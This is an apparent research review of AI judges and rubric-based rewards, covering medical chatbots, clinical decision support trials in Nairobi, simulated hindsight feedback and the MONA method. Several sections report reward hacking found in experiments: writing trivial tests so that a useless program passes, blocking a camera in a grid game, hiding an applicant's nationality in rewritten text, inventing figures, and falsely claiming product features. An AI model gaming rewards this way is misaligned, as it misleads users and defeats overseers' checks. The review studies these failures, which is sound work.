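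The comparison covers only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, not those written for single conversations. Judges that look equivalent on the shared criteria may differ on the rest. Gemma-4-31B was a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria, but on the shared ones it scored the same tested model 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

Hisada and colleagues' Japanese data are more favourable to AI judges. Two physicians reviewing the same replies agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, for an F1 of 0.756. All nine AI judges tested agreed more closely with the final physician labels than the two physicians did with each other, with F1 scores from 0.795 to 0.851. The comparison overstates the judges' advantage, however, because a review had already settled the physicians' disagreements before the labels were final.

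Agreement also depends on the subject. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people grading students' writing reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on 32 of 72 criteria for medical tasks, but on only 5 of 31 for economics. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five AI judges with three people. On factual questions about culture, the judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%.

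### A standard that judges share

AI judges often agree with one another more than with people, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports for all seven of its sets of graded-scale ratings. On one set, of essays by English learners, people put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, while no judge in one group of five put more than 4.2% there. The researchers suggest that human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how good a learner's essay must be to earn a top mark. They call this explanation exploratory, and a judge from another company came very close to human accuracy on the same essays. Still, the explanation shows how a judge could follow a rubric's wording without applying its author's standard.

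Making a rubric's wording clearer may not bring judges closer to expert raters. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither improved. So a developer who sees several judges give the same score cannot conclude that the rubric's author would give it too.

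### Christiano's conditions

Christiano's approval-directed agent does not need its overseer, Hugh, to be present, because it acts on an estimate of how Hugh would rate its actions. Its designers may replace Hugh with a more capable overseer. *Abstract approval-direction* also favours learning what people approve of from examples. An AI judge that applied a physician's criteria as she would apply them could stand in for her.

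Rubrics also meet his requirement that approval be well considered. For RubricBench, people wrote criteria independently, and a reviewer then reconciled the criteria. In the Japanese project, a specialist revised each case, two other physicians reviewed it, and another group settled any remaining disputes. These processes involve far more thought than a doctor can give each reply when marking in bulk.

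But Hugh considers a particular action, whereas the author of a rubric usually considers only the prompt. Suppose a reply to the exhausted patient asks whether she has also been feeling cold and gaining weight, and suggests testing her thyroid. A physician who read this might approve, and approve more strongly the longer she thought about it. If the rubric has no criterion about the thyroid, the suggestion adds nothing to the score. Likewise, a dangerous mistake that the author did not foresee would not lower it. The author's care in writing the rubric doesn't help here, because the author wrote it before the answer existed.

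The judge may also apply the criteria in ways their author would not. In one RubricBench example, the human rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that neither answer met this requirement, then chose the one that satisfied more criteria overall, treating a mandatory condition as one item among several. In another, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which an AI judge identified the main error in a student's solution but still gave too high a mark. The human experts consistently insisted on the steps the rubric required.

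Rubric training may also not meet Christiano's condition that the evaluator know what the agent knows. A judge that reads only the final answer may lack information that the policy found while producing it. The judge may also be less capable than the policy. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a weak judge could not tell expert human writing from a model's writing, even with rubrics.

### The comparison with preference reward models

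Defenders of the approval label can reply that most of these complaints apply equally to preference reward models. Nobody whose approval matters sees the answers that a reward model scores during training. The model relies on judgements people made earlier, and it makes mistakes that they would not make. Yet few would deny that its score is an indirect form of approval.

This answers the objection that the approving person is absent, but it is a weaker reply to the objection that the rubric comes before the answer. A typical rubric writer had to imagine the answers, whereas the annotators behind a reward model read real ones and reacted to what they found, including faults they would never have thought to list.

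The term "approval" therefore suits some designs better than others. It fits Rubric-ARM well if people supplied the preference labels, and it fits the Vanguard rubric fairly well, since experts had graded real rewrites before anyone wrote a criterion. It fits HealthBench less well. Physicians wrote the criteria, and some of them later graded real replies, but only on the 34 shared criteria. The term fits worst when a model writes the rubric from the prompt alone and a model applies it. No person then approves of anything, except in the remote sense that human preferences helped shape the models.

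### Whether a careless judge fails gracefully

Christiano expected a careless Hugh to produce only a lacklustre agent, and he thought people would soon notice the problem. He called this failing gracefully. How much harm a careless AI judge does depends on whether its mistakes are random.

Suppose the judge compares two answers, and its choice earns a reward of 1 while the other answer earns 0. If the judge picks the better answer with probability p, that answer's average lead is

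p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A good judge with p = 0.85 gives the better answer a lead of 0.7, while an inattentive judge with p = 0.6 gives it a lead of 0.2. If the inattentive judge's mistakes are random, training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but more weakly, and the result is the lacklustre model that Christiano predicted. At p = 0.5, the policy learns nothing useful.

Systematic mistakes are more harmful, because p can fall below one half for a whole class of answers. In one RubricBench example, a user asks what 120000 in savings will amount to after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. In another example, a user asks for code that converts every database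 query from one language to another, which is not feasible. The judge with the model-written rubric preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that admitted the limits and offered a partial solution.

The pattern was strongest on safety. With model-written rubrics, judges chose the better answer in only about 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, compared with about 90% or more with human rubrics. At p = 0.3 the better answer's average lead is −0.4, so training would favour the worse answer. There were only about 80 safety pairs, all chosen to be difficult, and Zhang and colleagues tested judges without training a policy on their verdicts. The result shows that such a reward can favour the worse answer, but not how often this happens in practice.

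Judges' errors also appear to be far from random. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three general-purpose judges on the items that a specialised judge, Jev, had most confidently got wrong. They repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Combining several judges' verdicts did not reliably improve on the best single judge, so a developer can't count on a larger panel to average out shared errors.

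Part of Christiano's claim still holds. A policy that learns to invent an interest rate is not pursuing a hidden goal against its user, and a developer could correct it with a better rubric. His claim that people would soon notice is harder to defend. He made an exception for an overseer who approves of actions that conceal the mistake, and a rubric that penalises admitting that information is missing has much the same effect, though nobody intended it. He also worried that an agent might find actions that distort the judgement of whoever views them, and researchers have since measured how policies exploit AI judges. During training, the developer would see the reward rise as the policy invented more figures, and would learn of the problem only if someone read the answers.

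## What an AI judge can tell about real results

If high-scoring answers tend to work out well and low-scoring ones badly, a rubric score is a proxy for results. It can then be useful even if it doesn't express anyone's approval, and it matters less who wrote the rubric.

### The case for a proxy

An ideal judge would grade each answer by

grade = P(good result | everything the judge can see)

Training on such grades would push the policy in the same direction, on average, as training on the results themselves, but with far less noise. Suppose that 70% of patients with two months of exhaustion and breathlessness recover after reading one reply, and 60% after reading another. If a developer tried each reply on one patient, the better reply would come out ahead 28% of the time and the worse one 18% of the time, with ties the rest of the time. The ideal judge would grade the better reply higher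 every time, in seconds rather than three months.

Real judges fall short of this partly because they lack knowledge, which a better model can remedy, and partly because they read only the answer. How much is missing from the answer depends on the task:

| Task | The result that matters | What the answer alone doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | The answer is true | The fact itself |
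| Diagnosis | It names the patient's actual illness | The completed case record |
| Treatment advice | The patient gets better | What the patient does next and how the illness responds |
| Essay | Its effect on readers | The readers' reactions |

When a judge grades a factual answer or a diagnosis, the fact it lacks often exists already, so a developer can supply it. The judge grades treatment advice and essays before their results exist, and reading an essay in full doesn't show what effect it will have.

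### Judges with reference answers

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked whether a judge with a reference answer could act as a "soft verifier". They gave 11 open models pairs of answers from five datasets in which people had marked the better one. With standard instructions and no reference, the judges picked the answer people preferred 72.3% of the time. This rose to 79.1% when the judges had a reference written by GPT-4o and detailed instructions on how to use it. Improved instructions without a reference raised the rate to only 73.7%, and a reference without detailed instructions raised it to only 74.0%.

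Weak judges gained the most. The weakest rose from 47.0% to 69.6%, while the strongest rose from 85.2% to 85.9%. The references also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

Shi and colleagues then trained two small policies, each acting as its own judge. Each policy wrote five answers to every instruction, compared them with one another, and learned to prefer the best to the worst. On two general tests, in which a stronger model compares answers with GPT-4's, policies that judged with references scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher than those that judged without them. The benefit was large for coding and maths, but in one of the two policies it was smaller for creative tasks, perhaps because a good story can differ from the reference in almost every respect.

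These results concern approval more than outcomes, because "accuracy" here means agreement with people's preferences and another model wrote the references. Like a rubric, a reference reflects only what its author knew, so it moves the grade towards an outcome signal only if it contains independently established facts, such as a test result.

A judge that relies on a reference can also penalise answers that improve on it. The judge instructions that worked best for Shi and colleagues discouraged content that went beyond the reference. That makes sense when the reference is complete, but it would count against a reply that included something the reference's author had missed.

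Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge source material that the policy never saw. A model used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents to write questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, saw only the question, while the judge could consult the passage when scoring the answer. After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on questions it hadn't trained on. It also beat the original model on four maths and science tests with fixed answers, which is better evidence because those scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. The comparison with the original model doesn't show how much of the gain came from the hidden passage.

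A passage like this helps the judge catch invented facts that sound plausible, and a patient's chart could do the same for medical answers. Splitting the grade into criteria also reduces random error. If the judge's errors on separate criteria are independent and each has variance τ², Bhattarai and colleagues show that the error in the total has variance

τ² / M, where M = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For the patient's rubric, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 4, M is about 3.6, so the variance falls to a little over a quarter of τ². The researchers point out that errors shared by the criteria do not average out. If the chart contains a wrong diagnosis, every criterion based on it will be wrong in the same direction, and adding more such criteria will make the score more consistent but not more accurate.

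Reference material improves the grade most when the judge needs to find a settled fact. The judge can learn from it that a patient has an underactive thyroid, but not whether she will take the tablets.

### Graded care and patients' health in Nairobi

To test whether a grade is a good proxy for health, researchers need to measure both the quality of care and patients' outcomes. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, measured both. They bear on AI judges only indirectly, because they graded clinicians' care with and without a language model's advice rather than a chatbot's replies to patients. But they do test whether care that looks better to a grader leaves patients better off.

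*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. By their ratings, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the main study period.

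The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the records:

| Reduction in errors | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

Both models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, so by the usual check they were good substitutes. Yet their ratings showed much larger benefits for history-taking and treatment than the physicians' ratings did. A language model had advised the clinicians on their notes, and language models then graded those notes. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it.

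Patients reported no clear difference. When Penda phoned them eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a trial to measure effects on patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, the practitioners who deliver most primary care in Kenya, to work with or without a later version of the tool. Research assistants enrolled 9,691 patients, phoned them 3 and 14 days later, and reached almost all of them. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying.

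Graded quality clearly improved. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better expert rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failure did not clearly change, occurring in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one more.

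One explanation is that better care prevented a few failures, but too few for the trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for the failure rate to halve, from 2% to 1%. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not their treatment is ideal, so better care can't lower the failure rate by much.

Another explanation is that the graders rewarded things that matter little to recovery. They judged care from the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the earlier study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The trial also found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly or diagnosing high blood pressure, although the estimates were imprecise. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to assume that a clear rise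 in graded quality means a similar improvement in health.

Because failures are rare, a proxy is also attractive for training. With a failure rate of 2%, a group of 16 patients would include no failures 72% of the time, so GRPO would learn nothing from most groups if it used treatment failure as the reward. Rubric scores would differ within almost every group, which gives GRPO something to learn from whether or not those differences predict recovery.

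The trial's outcome measure also relied partly on opinion. Treatment failure included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so two physicians had to review each reported event, with a third to settle disagreements. The evaluators didn't know which patients' clinicians had the tool, which protects the comparison from bias, but their reviews were still judgements.

Rubrics commonly check whether an answer follows accepted guidance, but an answer can pass that check and still be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an earlier AI tool. Physicians found that the tool's guidance matched local guidelines in 1,455 records but included actively harmful recommendations in 115. Only 14 records failed the guideline check, so at least 101 of those with harmful recommendations passed it. A judge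 that scored only adherence to guidelines would have given those records full marks.

### What people do with the answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much of a chatbot's advice is lost when people use it. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, chosen at random, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

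When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. The participants themselves then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

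The conversations suggest why. The researchers read 30 of them closely, and 16 began with a message that left out information the model needed. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants weren't much better at picking out the right ones. When two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

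A judge that graded the models' answers to the full scenarios would have missed most of this. The researchers checked two common substitutes for testing with people. A model's scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using it on the same topics. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it got better results than real people did, and its results were only weakly related to theirs.

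The study used hypothetical cases, so it measured decisions rather than health. Its models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones probably give better advice. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six newer models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 81.8% of tests on 60 written cases. Their accuracy still depended on what the user reported. In ordinary free text, they were right 84.7% of the time when the case included objective findings, but 72.6% when it contained only symptoms.

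ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI developed alongside HealthBench, scored 80.0% on the same cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that the service's mistakes can reach patients with no clinician in between, and that underestimating urgency is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. A rubric, unlike a simple accuracy figure, can weight these two errors differently. Checking whether the weights match the harm is hard, because few researchers have observed what people do after consulting a chatbot. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that experiments on symptom checking have mostly measured what people intended to do.

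### AI judges and readers

The result of an essay or story is its effect on the reader. Grammar and factual accuracy can be checked, but much of a text's quality can't. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) isolates the uncheckable part with 263 pairs of texts that are similar in length and free of grammatical and factual errors. Eleven professional evaluators, after eight hours of training, had scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark tests AI judges against those scores, so a verdict counts as correct when it matches expert opinion.

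Experts and ordinary readers often prefer different writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares the choices of 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. When the AI models had received only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing, with odds of 0.13 (roughly one to eight) of choosing the AI text for quality. The other readers leaned towards the AI text, with odds of 1.82.

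The gap between experts and ordinary readers depends on how good the AI writing is. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 82.7% of experts and 44.0% of ordinary readers preferred human writing to that of models working from instructions and examples. After the models had trained further on high-quality books, 62.2% of experts and 68.9% of ordinary readers preferred the AI writing. The two groups still gave different reasons. Ordinary readers tended to praise text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in a comparison based on David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences.

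An AI judge's scores may match the preferences of both experts and ordinary readers on some qualities, but only one group's on others. In the 2025 paper *Death of the Novel(ty)*, an AI judge scored passages for novelty and for pragmaticality, meaning roughly whether the wording makes sense in context. Both groups tended to prefer passages with higher novelty scores. Ordinary readers also tended to prefer passages with higher pragmaticality scores, but those scores did not predict experts' preferences at all. A developer who rewarded both qualities would therefore be training partly towards popular taste, perhaps without intending to.

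*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier comparisons of AI and human writing according to who judged them. Average readers rated the AI higher in two, including one against leading writers. Literary experts rated professional writers higher in two others. In the only comparison judged by a language model, AI and average human writers came out about equal. The studies used different texts, so their results can't be used to rank the judges, but they show how much the verdict can depend on the judge.

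A reader can also enjoy one story more than another while thinking it has less literary merit. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), participants rated the AI story more enjoyable than its human counterpart 67% of the time. When they thought the AI story was the kitschier of the two, 80.0% of those given a definition of kitsch based on fluency still enjoyed it more, compared with 28.6% of those whose definition called kitsch bad art. A rubric that penalised kitsch might therefore steer a policy away from stories that many readers like.

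The effect on readers is a less definite target than a patient's recovery. Ordinary readers in the 2025 comparison barely agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. A judge might learn to predict the average reaction of a large audience, which could be all a publisher needs, but it would still be a poor guide to how a particular reader will respond.

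### Grounded rewards and prejudgement

Readers' reactions are effects of the text, so they are grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense. An AI judge that reads only the final answer still makes a prejudgement, however extensive its knowledge.

A score can reflect real results even when a model computes it. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network as the reward function, which would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a number that suits the user's goal. For someone learning Spanish, it might use exam results. The user's satisfaction over time could correct how the network combines these signals. A judge that read three months of the exhausted patient's blood tests and symptom reports would fit this scheme, even if it scored them with a rubric.

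When a judge compares a diagnosis with the case record, the reward is harder to classify. It is close to an outcome signal, but the patient had the illness before the reply, so the comparison doesn't measure the reply's effects. More generally, an answer key can make a judge's verdict more factual, but it contains no information about what the answer led to.

Silver and Sutton worry that an agent without grounding will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". For example, a judge using a rubric written in 1980 would probably have penalised a reply that recommended antibiotics for a stomach ulcer, though doctors now prescribe them when a bacterium is the cause. A judge given a reference answer from the same period would have made the same mistake with more confidence, and only patients' recoveries could have corrected it.

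Grounded signals can also mislead. Korom and colleagues measured how often patients sought care elsewhere after a visit, a plausible sign of failed treatment. Patients did so in 7.9% of cases when a physician thought they had received inappropriate medication, and in 12.3% when all the medication was appropriate. The researchers suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the patients may explain the gap. Still, a policy rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere might learn to recommend unnecessary drugs, and a physician-written rubric could catch that.

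Silver and Sutton propose to handle such problems by letting users adjust the reward. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly disputes that the two know how to make powerful agents of this kind follow human commands or care about human welfare. This disagreement is about how to control the agent, and both sides can accept that consequences contain information that a prejudgement lacks.

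### Feedback with simulated hindsight

A judge may be able to get some of that information without waiting. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model simulate the consequences of advice before an evaluator scored it. Their main example is a shopping chatbot. For example, a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution asks it about three options. The chatbot can see the full list of features, but the customer can't.

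The researchers distinguish two ways of valuing the conversation. The foresight value is the benefit the customer expects, given what the customer believes after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is the benefit expected under a separate model of the world:

foresight value = E[U], using the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U], using the world model

The chatbot can change the customer's beliefs but not the world model. If the evaluator scores the conversation by foresight, the chatbot can raise its reward by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution, but this no longer helps if the evaluator first learns what the customer would have received.

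Liang and colleagues tested this with an AI evaluator, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer, simulated the purchase and compared pairs of conversations. They measured the true benefit U separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost 800 would score 0.8. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses.

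The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way:

| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result. Those early ratings were related to the true benefit for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. How well a prejudgement predicts results therefore depends both on the evaluator and on whether training has taught the policy to produce answers that look better than they are.

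A hindsight score is still an evaluator's opinion, but it takes consequences into account, which makes it a better proxy for results. Letting consequences influence approval also carries risks. The shopping task was unusually favourable to hindsight scoring because the simulator could check the purchase against a complete list of features, and the real customers in the study were choosing imaginary products.

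Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the world model is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words can't influence the world model's errors. A persuasive chatbot therefore can't sway the simulation, but the simulation can still be wrong. No list shows what will happen if the exhausted patient reads a given reply, so a model would have to simulate whether she books the blood test, what it finds and how she responds to treatment. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predicted what real people do with a chatbot's advice.

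## How far the reward reaches beyond the graded answer

An AI judge usually grades one finished answer, but the policy may have reasoned at length, searched the web or run code before writing it. Training adjusts those earlier steps too. The optimization horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards count when training adjusts a given step. With a short horizon, a web search gets credit only for the judge's rating of the search itself, while with a long one it gets credit for the grade on the final report, even if the judge would have disapproved of the search.

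Two developers can therefore use the same judge and rubric and still train policies that behave differently. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Google DeepMind's method based on Christiano's idea.

### Two training objectives

Farquhar and colleagues treat a task as a series of steps, each of which ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action at step i is the one that maximises

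r(i) + E[ γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T) ]

Here r(i) is the immediate reward, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. An action that brings no immediate reward can still be the best choice if it leads to a large reward later, which is why a chess program can learn to sacrifice a piece.

MONA drops the later rewards and puts an overseer's forecast in their place. The best action is now the one that maximises

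r(i) + A(i)

where A(i), the approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic because it considers only one step. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer can think as far ahead as she likes.

Suppose a research agent could spend its next step reading a long clinical guideline, which earns no immediate reward. Under ordinary training, it learns to read the guideline if attempts that included reading it tended to get better final grades. Under MONA, it learns to do so if the overseer judges, at that point, that reading it is sensible.

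Farquhar and colleagues prove what ordinary agents and MONA agents each have an incentive to control, meaning what an agent could set directly to earn a higher score. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every state and reward from then until the end of the task. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

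A MONA agent can still gain from single-step reward hacking, such as giving one misleading answer that fools the judge. The method addresses only multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. Training no longer rewards an early step for making a later trick possible. The theorem doesn't guarantee that multi-step hacks never appear, though, because a policy could find by chance a harmful plan in which every step looks good to the overseer.

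An agent trained without the later rewards can still be useful. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent is therefore optimal if the expert is, but approval of that quality is hard to get.

### An AI judge that checks tests

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, each with an input and the output a correct program should return. It then wrote a program, whose reward depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed. A frozen copy of the same model acted as an AI judge of the tests. It gave a test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was. The judge did not consider whether the tests covered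 the whole problem.

One problem in the data asks for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. A policy could write ten tests that all use isosceles triangles. Each test would be valid and correct, so the judge would give full marks, and a program that always returns "True" would pass. Suppose that a more varied set of tests also gets full marks, but that the policy's honest attempt at a program passes only seven of them. The experiment gave the judge's score a tenth of the weight of the program's score, so the credit for writing the tests would be:

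| | Judge's score, weighted | Share of tests passed | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten isosceles triangles | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Varied triangles | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training would favour the useless tests, while MONA would have no preference between the two sets. (The table leaves out a penalty for long programs, which would make the shortcut still more attractive.)

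The results largely matched this arithmetic. Over ten runs with each method, ordinary training produced simple tests and programs that passed them, earning a high measured reward, but those programs did badly on a separate set of good, held-out tests. The MONA policies earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests. Both kinds of policy tried the shortcut during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

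Both cases used the same judge, whose criteria left out coverage. This gap did little harm when the horizon was short, but the policy learned to exploit it when the horizon was long. A developer worried about gaps in a rubric can therefore shorten the horizon as well as improve the rubric.

The researchers designed the experiment to make cheating likely. They told the model that it was a bad programmer because it already solved such problems too well for training to improve it, and they believe this prompt affected what it tried. In early versions, the policy rarely attempted to cheat, and both methods led to good behaviour. The result is therefore good evidence that a long horizon reinforces this kind of shortcut once a policy finds it, but it doesn't show how often policies will find one.

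An accident in the loan-office experiment also suggests how strong later rewards can be. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the judge's penalty by mistake, so the policy earned a reward for mentioning an applicant's nationality in the rewritten application. Under ordinary training, this made almost no difference to what the policy learned. It still avoided open mentions and still encoded nationality in the text, because doing so improved the later loan decision. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

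### Blocking the camera

The two language-model experiments had only two steps each. To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can get two boxes into the hole and earn 2 points. Each move subtracts 0.01 points, so the penalty for the extra moves is far smaller than the gain from the second box.

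For approval, the researchers calculated how well an agent that played as intended could expect to do after each move. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and the MONA agent did not. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the exact rates from data that the original team had released, and added a third condition in which the approval came from a trained model:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
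|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns show a very large effect, though ordinary training does not always end in hacking. Farquhar and colleagues report that one of three ordinary runs with a neural network never learned to block the camera. They also started MONA from a policy that always blocked it, and training removed the habit about as quickly as MONA had learned the game from scratch. Without this test, MONA might have appeared safe only because its policies never tried the trick.

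The researchers also tried horizons between one step and the whole game. Longer horizons made hacking more likely, but they helped the agent complete the task when the approval was inaccurate. Even with very noisy approval, the researchers found a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. When they changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more moves, they could lengthen the horizon further before hacking appeared. In a real task, though, a developer rarely knows how many steps the shortest hack would take.

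The researchers had exact approval only because they could work out the intended way to play. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on sample moves. One estimated the probability that a move was part of intended play, the other estimated the probability that it was part of hacking, and the difference between the two served as the approval. In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it also seldom completed the task.

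That run trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and the 11.9% may be due to short training as much as to poor approval. The test-writing experiment is more informative about AI judges, because its approval came from a language model and its policies still learned to write better programs.

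### Forecasts and results

As the loan-office experiment showed, hacking returns when approval is based on how actions turned out instead of on forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task herself and approves an action if it would help her do so. This is also the most restrictive, because she must know how to complete the task. In the next safest, she predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. She could also hand the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market. Less safe still, she could simulate the rest of the task to see how it ends. In the least safe, she waits for the real result and bases her approval on it, which amounts to ordinary training.

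An AI judge could fall at different points in this range. If it is roughly as capable as the developer and rates each step by whether it seems sensible, it resembles the overseer who predicts usefulness. If it is much more capable, it resembles the prediction market, where Farquhar and colleagues point out a danger. In the loan example, traders might notice that the rewritten text hides the applicant's nationality, expect it to lead to a high reward, and bid up its price. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. A capable judge could make the same mistake if the developer asks it "Will this step lead to a high final score?", but it has less reason to if the developer asks "Is this a sensible step?"

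Simulated hindsight, which Liang and colleagues used for their shopping chatbot, is near the less safe end. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike MONA, it addresses the problem of a single conversation that misleads the customer. They would rather base approval on forecasts and deal with misleading answers in other ways, such as giving evaluators better help.

### Three answers, one judge

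Suppose a developer uses the same AI judge and the same rubric to train a medical model on three kinds of task. In each, the judge sees only the final answer. What differs is how much work comes before it:

| Task | Steps, as MONA counts them | The grade in relation to the answer | The grade in relation to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single chat reply | 1 | Approval | There is no earlier work |
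| A reply after long unseen reasoning | 1 | Approval | An end result |
| A report after a hundred tool calls | About 101 | Approval | An end result |

The labels in the third column assume that the grade does express someone's approval.

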